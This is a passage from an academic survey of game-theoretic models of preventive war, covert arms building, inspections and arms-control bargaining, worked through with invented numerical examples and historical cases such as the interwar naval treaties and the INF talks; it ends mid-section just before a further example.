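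In this theory, each side chooses its threat for its effect on the deal. If payments are in the same units as payoffs and the joint payoff under the deal is 0, an equal split of the gain from agreeing gives the builder half of its threat payoff minus the preventer's. The builder therefore wants to maximize this difference, and the preventer wants to minimize it. This makes the choice of threats a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, even though the original game is not zero-sum. The table gives the builder's payoff minus the preventer's.

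| | Preventer holds | Preventer strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Builder refrains | 0 | 1 |
| Builder builds | 28 | −1 |

Here too, no pair of certain threats is stable. Suppose the preventer threatens to strike with probability *t*. The difference is *t* if the builder refrains and 28 − 29*t* if it builds, and these are equal when *t* = 28/30. The same method gives a probability of 1/30 for the builder's threat to build. The value of the game is 28/30, and the payment is half of that, or about 0.47. With binding threats, the builder gets less than half of the 1 it would get in the ordinary equilibrium.

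Without enforcement, these threats would not be believable. If the builder built only one time in thirty, holding would cost the preventer an average of 20/30, or 0.67, while striking would cost 6, so after a breakdown the preventer would rather hold than carry out its threat to strike 93 per cent of the time. Facing a strike probability of 28/30, the builder expects −4.67 if it refrains and −6 if it builds, so it would rather not build at all. Although each threat would be useful before a breakdown if believed, a rival that understands these incentives can ignore it.

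This problem remains even if a court or an alliance can enforce the treaty, because binding agreements and binding threats are separate assumptions. Either body might well punish a builder that took the money and then built, but it is much harder to imagine one forcing a reluctant government to bomb its neighbour because talks had failed.

Changes in the parameters also affect the payment differently under the two theories. With binding threats, doubling *g* raises the payment slightly, from 0.467 to 0.475, instead of lowering it, and doubling *L* raises it to 0.48. If *d* doubles to 10, a strike hurts the builder more than the preventer, so the preventer threatens to attack for certain and the builder pays 2 instead of 1. That threat is the least believable, because the builder's best response to it is to refrain from building.

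In an intermediate case, only the preventer can commit to what it will do after a breakdown. If it commits to striking with probability 0.8, and the builder then refrains, the breakdown payoffs are −4 and −4.8, and the equal split is 0.4. The preventer does slightly better than when both can commit, because the builder cannot respond with a threat of its own.

*A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) gives Nash's theory firmer support. It develops a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue about how to choose among the equilibria of his two-stage game. It then applies similar reasoning to two players who face each other indefinitely and can sign contracts, and finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's setting. This result may suit a long rivalry better than a single crisis, because in a single build-or-prevent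 game the preventer has no later rounds in which to benefit from carrying out a threat.

### Offers and counteroffers with a game in between

Real negotiators can usually make another offer after a refusal, and the dispute continues in the meantime. In the standard model of such talks (Rubinstein, 1982), two sides take turns making offers until one accepts. Both sides lose from delay because each values a payoff one period later at a fraction δ of the same payoff now. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds a game that the two sides play after every refusal. This game determines their payoffs for that period, and then the side that refused makes a counteroffer. An accepted offer is binding and settles every later period.

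Suppose the build-or-prevent game is played after each refusal, with all payoffs and payments now counted per period. If both sides use the usual mixed strategies every time, whatever has happened before, neither can gain by departing from them. Busch and Wen prove that the sides then agree at once. In the example, the terms come from two conditions. When the builder makes the offer, it asks for the most the preventer will pay to avoid one period at −6 followed by its own counteroffer. When the preventer makes the offer, it pays just enough to match one period at −4 followed by the builder's counteroffer. Writing *x*<sub>B</sub> and *x*<sub>P</sub> for the two offers:

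- *x*<sub>B</sub> = 6(1 − δ) + δ*x*<sub>P</sub>
- *x*<sub>P</sub> = −4(1 − δ) + δ*x*<sub>B</sub>

With δ = 0.9, the payment is 1.26 if the builder makes the first offer and 0.74 if the preventer does. As δ approaches 1, both payments approach 1, the equal split. The large advantage of making a final offer nearly disappears when the other side can refuse and quickly make a counteroffer.

A side's bargaining power in this model comes only from what it would get in periods when it refuses an offer. The proposer has to match that amount and keeps the rest. The proposer's own payoff after a refusal doesn't affect the terms, because the offer is accepted.

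Other equilibria also exist. Fernandez and Glazer (1991), in *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents*, study wage talks in which a union decides in each period whether to strike. In some equilibria the union strikes for several periods before the two sides settle, although both are rational and fully informed. They suggest that the same reasoning applies to tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars in general. Busch and Wen report that Haller and Holden (1990) reached the same conclusion with a similar model, in which the union also decides whether to strike separately from whether to refuse the firm's offer.

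Busch and Wen explain how the extra equilibria arise. If the sides always play the same way after a refusal, there is only one acceptable offer. But they can make their play depend on who refused and on what each did earlier. In one of their examples, the game after a refusal is a prisoner's dilemma. When player 2 refuses, player 1 makes a choice that lowers its own payoff by 0.2 and gives player 2 a payoff of 0.6. Player 2's next offer then compensates player 1 for the 0.2. This makes refusing more attractive to player 2, so player 1 has to offer more. If both are very patient, player 1's share of the prize falls from 0.5 to 0.3. In a second example, player 1 would lose more from the sacrifice than player 2 would gain, so compensation is never worthwhile, and the only equilibrium is immediate agreement.

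The build-or-prevent game is of the first kind. Putting its payoffs into the formulas of Busch and Wen shows that very patient sides could settle on any payment from about −0.1 to 4.2. In the equilibrium that is best for the builder:

- When the builder refuses an offer, it builds with probability 0.3 and the preventer holds for certain. The builder expects 2.4 in that period.
- When the preventer refuses an offer, it gets −6.

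The payment of 4.2 is halfway between 2.4 and 6. The preventer is willing to hold because odds of 0.3 leave it indifferent between holding and acting. The builder could get 8 instead of 2.4 by building for certain. But the two sides would then switch to an equilibrium with a much lower payment, and a patient builder would lose more than it gained.

In the equilibrium that is best for the preventer, if the preventer refuses an offer, the builder does not build and the preventer strikes with probability 0.8, for an expected loss of 4.8. If the builder refuses an offer, the preventer always strikes and the builder gets −5. The midpoint between −5 and 4.8 is −0.1.

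The same switching can sustain delay. Each side makes an unacceptable demand and refuses the other's, because the first to concede would be treated as having deviated and would get its worst equilibrium. Neither side will accept less than its worst equilibrium payoff, which limits the waste. In the example, these payoffs are −0.1 for the builder and −4.2 for the preventer, so the joint payoff cannot fall below −4.3. If the sides play their usual mixed strategies while they wait, with a joint loss of 10 per period, the delay can take up at most 43 per cent of the discounted future. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, that is about 11 years, during which the preventer strikes in most periods.

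This qualifies the claim that full information and binding deals guarantee agreement. They do when one side makes a single final offer, or when the sides take turns making offers and play after a refusal does not depend on the past. If it does depend on the past, war can come before the deal. Randomization itself is again not the cause, since the union in Fernandez and Glazer's model can strike without randomizing.

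There is good reason to discount the wide range of payoffs in section 4.3 for this dispute, because it relies on each side seeing everything the other did in earlier periods, including the probabilities it used. Busch and Wen acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive and say that dropping it would narrow the range without changing the general character of the results. *Negotiation games with unobservable mixed disagreement actions* (Busch and Wen 2001) returns to the case without this assumption. But in a build-or-prevent game, the preventer cannot even see whether the builder has built, let alone the probability with which it chose to build. A builder supposed to build with probability 0.3 could build every time and hope that nobody noticed, which would make it difficult to apply the penalties that sustain the extreme payments.

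The model also starts each period afresh, whereas a bomb built this year still exists next year. It therefore fits disputes over something the builder must keep producing or renewing, such as annual missile output, better than disputes over a first nuclear weapon. For a first weapon, a single round of talks followed by a single hidden choice is probably a better model, and it gives a definite range.

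### What a mediator can do without enforcement

If no deal is in force, a mediator might still try to reduce the damage by advising each side privately. Suppose the mediator draws one of the four outcomes at random, using probabilities that both sides know, and tells each side only its own part. The builder hears "build" or "refrain", and the preventer hears "strike" or "hold". If each side finds it worthwhile to follow its advice, given what it can infer from that advice about what the other was told, the probabilities form a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

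Such advice can help in the crisis game with two pure-strategy equilibria described earlier. The mediator tosses a coin and tells one state to escalate and the other to back off. Each state knows from its own instruction what its rival will do, and its best response is to obey. Each state's expected payoff is 0 instead of −0.2, and war never happens.

In the build-or-prevent game, advice of this kind cannot improve on the mixed equilibrium. Building instead of refraining gains the builder 8 if the preventer holds and loses it 2 if the preventer strikes. The builder will therefore follow advice to refrain only if a strike is then at least four times as likely as a hold, and advice to build only if a strike is then at most four times as likely as a hold. So strikes must be at least as frequent when the builder refrains as when it builds.

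The preventer, by contrast, gains 14 by striking instead of holding if the builder has built, and loses 6 if the builder has refrained. It will obey an instruction to strike only if, given that instruction, building is at least 3/7 as likely as refraining. It will obey an instruction to hold only if, given that instruction, building is at most 3/7 as likely as refraining. The preventer will therefore obey both instructions only if strikes are at least as frequent when the builder builds as when it refrains.

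Both requirements can hold only if strikes are equally frequent in the two cases. The builder then learns nothing about the preventer's instructions from its own. The ratio of strike to hold must be exactly 4 to 1 and the ratio of build to refrain exactly 3 to 7, which gives the mixed-strategy probabilities of 0.8 for strike and 0.3 for build. The same argument works for any payoffs that produce the best-reply cycle in a two-by-two game, but it can fail when the players have more than two choices each.

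A mediator who can only advise therefore leaves the breakdown payoffs at −4 and −6, so the terms of an earlier deal stay the same even if both sides expect mediation after a breakdown. A mediator who could inspect the builder's sites and tell the preventer the truth would help much more, because that would end the cycle.

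## Agreements that nobody enforces, with imperfect intelligence

Most preventers have no inspector who sees everything, so they rely on spies and satellites, which can miss a weapons programme. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro work out what happens when intelligence is imperfect and no outside power can enforce a deal. They argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, rather than from economic growth, which theories of preventive war often take as their starting point. A state chooses whether to invest in its military, so the threat of attack may deter it, whereas a rival can do little to discourage economic growth.

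### Intelligence that can miss a programme

The simplest version of the model has two periods, in each of which two sides divide a prize worth 1. The builder (the "target" in the paper) first decides in secret whether to invest in a weapon at cost *k*. The preventer (the "deterrer") then receives an intelligence report. If the builder has invested, the report shows this with probability *p*<sub>s</sub>. The report never shows an investment that was not made, so its only possible error is to miss one.

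After reading the report, the preventer either attacks or offers the builder a share of the prize. If it doesn't attack, any investment produces a weapon by the second period, when the sides divide the prize again. If it attacks, the builder is still unarmed in the second period.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a war against an unarmed builder gives the builder 0.2 and the preventer 0.6, and destroys the remaining 0.2. An armed builder would get 0.6 from a war. Building costs 0.1, and neither side discounts the future. The preventer makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so in peacetime it gives the builder only what the builder could get by fighting, which is 0.2 without the weapon and 0.6 with it.

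The weapon thus moves *g* = 0.4 from the preventer to the builder in the second period. An attack lowers the preventer's first-period payoff from 0.8 to 0.6, a loss of *c* = 0.2. The builder gets 0.2 in that period either way, so the preventer bears the whole loss from the war.

Peace can fail only if all three of these conditions hold:

- *g* > *k*, so the weapon is worth its cost if the preventer never attacks.
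- *g* > *c*, so the preventer would rather attack than face the weapon.
- (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)*g* > *k*, so the weapon is still worth its cost if the preventer attacks only after an alarm.

If the sides discount the future, δ*g* replaces *g* throughout. As in the simpler game, neither side mixes if the weapon is not worth its cost or if an attack would cost more than the weapon. Here, intelligence also matters. If it is good enough to break the last condition, the threat of an attack after an alarm is enough to deter building, so the preventer can trust a clean report.

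### Why better intelligence means more building and fewer wars

If all three conditions hold, the preventer always attacks after an alarm. Otherwise both sides mix. The builder invests with probability *q*, and the preventer offers peace after a clean report with probability *r*.

An investment pays off only if the intelligence misses it and the preventer then offers peace. That happens with probability (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)*r*, so the builder is indifferent when (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)*rg* = *k*. This gives

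*r* = *k* / [(1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)*g*]

The preventer's indifference condition applies after a clean report. Such a report comes either from a builder that refrained, with probability 1 − *q*, or from one that invested and escaped detection, with probability *q*(1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>). The chance of a hidden programme behind a clean report is therefore *q*(1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)/(1 − *qp*<sub>s</sub>). The preventer is indifferent when this chance multiplied by *g* equals *c*, which gives

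*q* = *c* / [*p*<sub>s</sub>*c* + (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)*g*]

With no intelligence, *q* = *c*/*g* and the preventer attacks with probability 1 − *k*/*g*. These are the probabilities in the simultaneous game when the builder's gain and the preventer's loss both equal *g*. The table shows what happens in the example as intelligence improves.

| Chance of detection | Builder invests | Peace offer after a clean report | War | Mistaken share of wars | Weapon appears |
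|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 71% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 67% | 25% | 17% |
| Just below 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.75 or more | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | none | 0% |

Investment rises at first because a clean report becomes more reassuring. If the builder still invested half the time when the chance of detection was 0.5, the chance of a hidden programme after a clean report would be only one in three. The preventer would then never attack after a clean report, so the builder would always want to invest. The builder has to invest with probability two thirds to bring the chance of a hidden programme after a clean report back to one half.

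War becomes less likely anyway, because the risk of detection helps deter the builder. The preventer can attack less often after a clean report and still keep the builder indifferent between investing and refraining. With six builders and a detection chance of 0.5, on average two invest and are detected, two invest and are not, and two refrain. The preventer attacks the two it has detected and half of the other four, which makes four wars, one of them against a builder that had not invested.

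When the chance of detection is just below 0.75, the builder invests 80 per cent of the time and the preventer attacks only after an alarm. Slightly better intelligence stops investment and war completely. Debs and Monteiro prove that, in general, a better signal makes war possible in fewer cases, less likely where it remains possible, and less often mistaken. The last result depends partly on the assumption that intelligence never raises a false alarm, since a preventer that trusted a false alarm would attack a builder that had not invested.

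The figures also imply that, below the threshold, better intelligence benefits neither side. Whatever the chance of detection, the builder expects a total of 0.4 over the two periods and the preventer expects 1.4. If neither weapons nor war were a danger, the preventer would get 1.6. The missing 0.2 is the average loss from fighting and building combined. With no intelligence it is (0.75 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.1), and with a detection chance of 0.5 it is (0.67 × 0.2) + (0.67 × 0.1). A preventer that raised its chance of detection from 0 to 0.7 would fight fewer wars but face an armed rival more often, leaving it exactly as well off as before. The surplus from a binding agreement would also remain 0.2.

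### When the choice comes round again

Without an outside enforcer, the preventer in the two-period game cannot get the builder to hold back in exchange for concessions. In the last period the preventer has no reason to give an unarmed builder more than 0.2, and the builder knows this. A longer relationship could make an agreement self-enforcing, because each side can lose future benefits if it cheats.

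In the infinite-horizon version, the sides divide a prize of 1 in every period and discount the future by the factor δ. Once built, a weapon lasts forever. An attack on an unarmed builder prevents it from building for the next *N* periods. A second attack during that time does not lengthen the delay.

Consider first how the sides behave without a deal, when their choices depend only on whether the builder is armed and whether it is currently able to build. (Game theorists call this a Markov perfect equilibrium.) Let δ = 0.9 and *N* = 5, and keep the other numbers. With a detection chance of 0.5, whenever the builder is able to build:

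- it invests with probability 0.026
- the preventer offers peace after a clean report with probability 0.056
- war breaks out with probability 0.95

About 97 per cent of these wars are mistaken. The preventer is willing to attack whenever it thinks the chance of a hidden programme is above about 1.3 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the two-period game. The threshold is so low because the weapon would leave the preventer 0.4 worse off in every later period, not just in one.

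As in the one-shot game, the builder gains nothing from the option to build. It averages 0.2 per period, the same as it would get by always refraining, because the preventer offers it 0.2 in a period of peace and a war also yields 0.2.

The preventer bears the whole loss. Because it too is indifferent, its expected payoff is the same as if it attacked at every opportunity, once every six periods. Each attack costs 0.2. Spread over six periods with discounting, the cost is

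(1 − δ)*c* / (1 − δ<sup>*N*+1</sup>) = 0.043 per period

so the preventer averages 0.757 instead of 0.8. This division of the loss follows from the preventer's power to make all the offers. If the builder normally received some of the gains from peace, attacks would hurt it as well, as they did in the example with damage *d*.

### What a lasting deal has to pay

A binding agreement would be easy to reach. The breakdown payoffs are 0.2 and 0.757 per period, so both sides would gain if the builder refrained from building in return for an extra payment of between 0 and 0.043 per period.

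Without enforcement, the payment also has to outweigh the temptation to cheat. Suppose the preventer offers a fixed share *z* after every clean report and attacks after an alarm. If either side visibly breaks the deal, both go back to the mixed strategies for good. A builder that keeps the deal gets *z* in every period, which is worth 10*z* when δ = 0.9.

If it cheats when the chance of detection is 0.5, it pays 0.1 to invest. Half the time the preventer catches it, and it gets 0.2 per period from then on, worth 2 in total. Otherwise it gets *z* in the current period and 0.6 in every later one, worth *z* + 5.4. The builder therefore keeps the deal only if

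10*z* ≥ −0.1 + (0.5 × 2) + 0.5(*z* + 5.4)

or *z* ≥ 0.379. The preventer has to pay 0.179 more than the builder's war value in every period. With a detection chance of 0.9 the same calculation gives *z* ≥ 0.226, an extra payment of only 0.026.

But the preventer can cheat too. It gains less from the deal as the payment grows, while its payoff from attacking stays the same. A successful attack also keeps the builder unarmed for a time without any payment. At *z* = 0.379, the preventer would get 0.621 per period from the deal, compared with 0.757 from the usual round of wars.

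The preventer's most profitable way to cheat is slightly different. It can withhold the extra payment for one period, during which the builder still accepts 0.2, and face the fighting only from the next period on. The deal must therefore cost it no more than the discounted cost of that fighting, 0.9 × 0.043 = 0.038. Debs and Monteiro combine the two limits in a single condition:

[(1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)δ*g* − (1 − δ)*k*] / [*p*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)δ] ≤ δ(1 − δ)*c* / (1 − δ<sup>*N*+1</sup>)

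The left side is the smallest extra payment that keeps the builder from investing, and the right side is the largest that the preventer will keep making. With a detection chance of 0.5, the deal fails because the builder needs at least 0.179 and the preventer will pay at most 0.038. With a detection chance of 0.9, the builder needs only 0.026, which the preventer will pay. The deal holds when the detection chance is above about 0.87. From about 0.97, the threat of attack is enough to deter building without any extra payment.

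Between those two figures, better intelligence reduces the payment the builder would need to refrain from building. It also does so below 0.87, but not by enough to make a deal possible, so the sides keep fighting.

Debs and Monteiro consider only peaceful deals with a constant payment, and assume that the sides fight if no such deal works. This restriction probably makes little difference. After cheating, the builder already gets only its war value and the preventer only what it could secure by attacking at every chance, so there is little room for a harsher punishment. The assumption that intelligence gives no false alarms matters more. Under a successful deal the builder never invests, so there is never an alarm and the deal lasts for ever. If intelligence sometimes mistook a fertilizer plant for a weapons site, the same rules would eventually lead to an attack on a builder that had kept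 its word.

*Patience does not help.* In many repeated games, people who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation, because the loss of later benefits outweighs any immediate gain from cheating. Here the gain from cheating lies mostly in the future as well, since a weapon keeps its value for ever. A more patient builder therefore demands a larger payment. As δ approaches 1, the condition becomes

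(1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>)*g* ≤ *c* / (*N* + 1)

In the example the deal then requires a detection chance of about 0.92, up from 0.87.

Effective strikes make deals harder too. The longer an attack keeps the builder from trying again, the less often the preventer must repeat it, and the less it will offer to avoid fighting. The next table keeps δ at 0.9. Its last column gives the share of wars that are mistaken when the chance of detection is 0.5 and there is no deal.

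| An attack stops building for | Largest extra payment | Detection needed for a deal | Mistaken share of wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.095 | 0.72 | 92% |
| 5 periods | 0.038 | 0.87 | 97% |
| Ever | 0.018 | 0.92 | 99% |

When a strike has longer-lasting effects, the preventer will attack on a weaker suspicion, so the builder must invest less often to keep the preventer indifferent between attacking and not attacking. The probability of war at each opportunity falls slightly because there are fewer programmes to detect, but a larger share of attacks hit builders that had not invested. This may weaken the argument, which air forces tend to make, that more effective strikes strengthen their governments' position.

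### Deals when nobody would fight

An attack may also do the preventer more harm than good. Suppose the weapon would raise the builder's share only from 0.2 to 0.3 a period, and an attack would stop building for just one period. A preventer that expects the builder to try again as soon as possible would have to keep attacking, and it would lose more from the wars than from the weapon. With poor intelligence, the builder builds for certain and the preventer accepts it.

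The two sides could still save the cost of building. But a builder that gets caught now loses very little, because the preventer won't attack. The builder forfeits the extra payment for one period and then has its weapon. A self-enforcing deal therefore has to pay the builder almost the weapon's full value and needs a detection chance of about 0.88. At that detection chance, the payment is 0.081 a period, nearly the most the preventer would pay.

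From about 0.89 there are two equilibria without payment. If the preventer expects one attack to end the builder's attempts, it will attack after an alarm, and the builder never invests. If it expects a new attempt as soon as the delay is over, it won't attack, and the builder invests for certain. The payoffs do not determine which equilibrium the sides will play.

Spaniel (2019) gets a more optimistic result from another infinite-horizon model of power shifts that a state chooses to invest in. When neither a credible threat of preventive war nor a high cost of building already rules out a weapon, the declining state offers concessions in line with the weapon's value, and the rising state accepts at once. The declining state keeps making concessions because the programme would restart if it stopped. The preventer in Debs and Monteiro's model has a similar reason to continue its concessions,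 but it may not notice if the builder accepts them and builds anyway.

Real programmes also take years, and a preventer can watch them progress. In a model by Bas and Coe, the observing state sees this progress imperfectly and waits to attack until a weapon seems imminent. Both the programme's advances and their detection are partly random, so the observer may attack by mistake or be surprised by a finished weapon. A related theory by Bas and Coe finds that deals are most likely either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when the preventer believes the programme is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, even though immediate war would follow if it broke down. A builder that expects to be offered a late deal will therefore refuse an early one. A preventer known for generous late deals may have trouble persuading builders to stop sooner.

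### Inspections that reveal too much

So far the chance of detection has been fixed, but a builder that wanted a deal could raise it by inviting inspectors. With the numbers used above, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 would turn repeated war into a stable peace that leaves both sides better off, so it is not obvious why builders don't always invite them.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. More transparency makes the builder's promise more credible but can make the preventer's promise not to attack less credible.

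In their model the builder chooses in every period whether to be open or closed to monitoring. An investment costs *k* and produces the weapon with probability λ. If it doesn't, the builder can try again, but monitoring detects the attempt with probability τ. The preventer can end the game at any time with a costly response, which may stand for war, sanctions or building up its own arms. A deal without inspections works if

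δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the surplus from agreement, and *G* is how much more the builder would get with the new weapon than if the deal collapsed. The right side is the expected gain from one secret attempt. The left side is the most the builder can lose if the attempt is discovered, either because monitoring detects it or because it succeeds and the weapon becomes visible.

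For example, suppose the whole future is worth 100 and δ is 0.99. If the deal collapses there is a war, worth 60 to the preventer and 30 to the builder, so the surplus is 10. The builder would get 80 with the new weapon, so *G* is 50. An attempt costs 0.5 and succeeds one time in ten. A deal then requires at least a 39 per cent chance of detecting an unsuccessful attempt. If satellites and spies give only a 20 per cent chance, the builder has to let inspectors in.

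Suppose inspections raise the chance of detection to 45 per cent but also reveal military secrets, which shift some of the value of a war from the builder to the preventer. The builder can always expel the inspectors and then build, which is worth about 34.5 to it (a one-in-ten chance of 80 and a nine-in-ten chance of 30, minus the cost). A deal must give the builder at least that much, which leaves the preventer at most 65.5.

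A deal is still possible if attacking an open builder is worth 64 to the preventer, but at 66 the preventer would rather attack than accept any terms that would keep the builder from expelling the inspectors. Less intrusive inspections would reveal fewer secrets but may not detect enough cheating to satisfy the preventer.

Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal is always possible when monitoring reveals nothing of military value, even if the monitoring is imperfect. They treat this as a correction to Debs and Monteiro, arguing that hidden building alone cannot explain war because the builder could choose to reveal what it is doing. The builder hides its work only if the other side might exploit the access that monitoring requires, so an inability to commit causes the lack of information.

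This result assumes that each period is short enough that a single secret attempt is unlikely to succeed before the preventer can react. If the chance of success in one period of the example is raised from 10 to 25 per cent, a secret attempt is worth about 11.9 to the builder, but the threatened loss is only 9.9 even with perfect monitoring. The guarantee therefore does not cover a weapon that a builder could finish between two inspections. For such weapons, Debs and Monteiro's emphasis on what the preventer can see in time still seems right.

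The proofs in Coe and Vaynman's appendix also show that, without a deal, the builder stays closed even though everyone knows it is investing. Openness would weaken it in a war and so lead the preventer to offer less or attack.

### Which arms states have agreed to limit

The model implies that a weapon's physical nature affects whether states can limit it. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Fissile material is produced slowly in a few large plants, whereas weapons could be made at many military bases, and the work could look like ordinary explosives testing. A limit of 100 warheads should also need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads would matter less. Inspections are less dangerous for a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants because it has fewer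 secrets near the sites that inspectors visit.

The historical evidence covers the great powers between the two world wars, the superpowers during the Cold War, and Iraq before 2003. The interwar powers agreed to limit large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without providing for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought it "clearly unnecessary" to investigate the number of ships and the size of their guns. The same powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, and conscription could expand an army quickly, so limits on either would have required inspectors.

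Inspections were technically possible, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles and thought this had worked. Britain objected because inspectors would have found how small its stocks of war material were. This case fits the argument less well than the naval case. British officials worried that France would stop relying on Britain's guarantee against a German attack, whereas in the model the danger is that the inspecting side will use what it learns against the side it inspects. Both are risks of transparency, but only the one in the model involves a preventer that cannot commit.

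The negotiations on intermediate-range nuclear missiles are a better test, because the two states and the weapons stayed the same while the inspections changed. In the first round (1980–83), the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections in their own plants either. In the second round (1985–87), the United States proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing details of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the two governments judged the risk acceptable and signed a treaty.

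Even here the inspections were not the only change, because Soviet political leaders had also come to believe that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. It is hard to tell whether the leaders would have accepted the new procedures without that belief, or whether a government that wants an agreement simply finds the risks smaller. Coe and Vaynman also report that the arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of global military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important these cases are, but not how much of the spending safer inspections would have prevented.

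Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary, uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

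## Secret building before the talks begin

When the builder randomizes its hidden choice before the talks, only the builder knows whether it has built. This private information can make the talks fail, even if an outside power would enforce any deal the two sides reached.

### Why certainty about arms cannot last

Meirowitz and Sartori find that states would keep each other uncertain about their arms. The reason is easiest to see in a simpler model from *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019), where only one side can arm. The builder secretly decides whether to arm. The preventer then offers it a share of a prize worth 1, and there is a war if the builder refuses.

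Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 1 and arming costs 0.1. A war is worth 0.3 to an armed builder and 0.1 to an unarmed one. A war against an armed builder also destroys 0.3 of the prize, which leaves 0.4 for the preventer.

If the preventer were sure that the builder had armed, it would offer 0.3. An unarmed builder would accept that offer too, so the builder could save the 0.1 it would spend on arms and get the same deal. If the preventer were sure that the builder had not armed, it would offer only 0.1. The builder could then arm, refuse the offer and get 0.3 from a war, which leaves 0.2 after subtracting the 0.1 spent on arms. The preventer therefore cannot be both certain and correct about whether the builder has armed.

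In equilibrium the builder arms with probability 0.4, and the preventer makes the low offer with probability 0.5 and the high one otherwise. The payoffs confirm that neither side can gain by changing its odds:

- arming is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the builder, whichever offer it receives
- not arming is worth (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.2 to the builder
- the high offer leaves the preventer 0.7
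- the low offer is worth (0.4 × 0.4) + (0.6 × 0.9) = 0.7 to the preventer

War breaks out when an armed builder receives the low offer, which happens 20 per cent of the time. Some risk of war is unavoidable in this model. If the preventer made only offers that every builder would accept, an armed builder would get no more than an unarmed one, and nobody would have a reason to arm. All the wars in the model are against armed builders, so none is a mistake in the way that a preventive strike on an unarmed builder would be.

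Raising the cost of arming from 0.1 to 0.15 makes war more likely. The builder still arms 40 per cent of the time, but the preventer makes the low offer 75 per cent of the time, which raises the risk of war to 30 per cent. Above a cost of 0.2, the builder stops arming and the risk disappears. In the earlier game, where the preventer could only strike or hold, a higher cost of building led to fewer strikes because a strike wiped out the builder's investment. Here, a low offer hurts only a builder that has not armed, so when arms cost more, low offers must become more common to keep arming worthwhile.

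Outside help can backfire in a similar way. If relief for the victims of war raised the share of the prize left after a war with an armed builder from 0.7 to 0.8, and the builder still received the same fraction of what was left, the builder would arm 55 per cent of the time. The risk of war would rise to 23 per cent.

Meirowitz and Sartori argue that their theory explains why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power. Both facts fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. States also hide war plans that would fail if the enemy knew of them, as Japan did in 1904, and this reason for secrecy does not depend on mixed strategies.

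### Unseen investment before a sale

Economists study a peaceful version of this problem, in which a buyer can spend money before a sale to make the product more useful, for instance by training staff to operate a machine. According to Kraehmer, a seller that can see how much the buyer values the product and has all the bargaining power will take all the gains from trade. The buyer expects this and does not invest.

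Hiding the investment does not help much if the seller names a single price. Suppose the machine costs the seller nothing and is worth 1 to the buyer, or 2 if the buyer has invested 0.5. In equilibrium, the buyer invests half the time, and the seller charges 1 or 2 with equal probability. A quarter of the time, the buyer has not invested and the price is 2, so there is no sale. The buyer's expected gain is zero and the seller's is 1, the same as if investment were impossible.

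Gul (2001), in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, finds that the buyer invests efficiently if the seller can make repeated offers with little time between them, although the seller still takes the whole surplus. A seller who has asked too much can soon ask for less, so a refusal delays the sale instead of preventing it. In the example, the total gain would approach 1.5.

The remedy only partly applies to weapons. A refused offer may lead to war before anyone can make another. Weapons also mostly shift value from one side to the other, whereas training staff creates it, so the efficient investment in weapons is usually zero. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013) argue that institutions that reduce the chance of war may even lead states to enter more disputes and arm for them.

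### When the preventer can attack or pay

In *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen 2010), the preventer can also attack, which brings the model closer to a build-or-prevent game. The builder is one of two types, and only the builder knows which. A "motivated" builder values a weapon at *g*, and its weapon would reduce the preventer's payoff by *L*. A "normal" builder gets nothing from keeping a weapon, and its weapon would not harm the preventer.

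After the builder's hidden choice, the preventer either attacks or offers a payment for verified disarmament. A builder that refuses the payment keeps any weapon it has. An attack leaves the preventer worse off if the builder is armed. In a war, a weapon is worth more to the builder than it costs, so a builder that was sure of an attack would arm. In the earlier example, by contrast, a strike always stopped the weapon, so a builder that was sure of an attack would not build one.

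A positive payment requires uncertainty, so no pure-strategy equilibrium can include one. Suppose the preventer were certain to offer a payment large enough for an armed, motivated builder to accept. An unarmed builder would receive the same offer, so neither type of builder would spend money on arming. But an unarmed builder has nothing to withhold and will accept an offer of zero, so the preventer would have no reason to pay.

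The model also has pure-strategy equilibria. If a weapon costs the motivated builder more than it is worth to that builder, nobody arms and the preventer does nothing. If the expected harm from a weapon is small compared with the cost of attacking or paying, the motivated builder arms and the preventer tolerates it. If attacking costs much less than both the expected harm and the payment, both types arm because they expect an attack, and the preventer attacks because it expects them to be armed.

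Payments appear in a mixed equilibrium that Benson and Wen label OFFER. Take these numbers, again invented:

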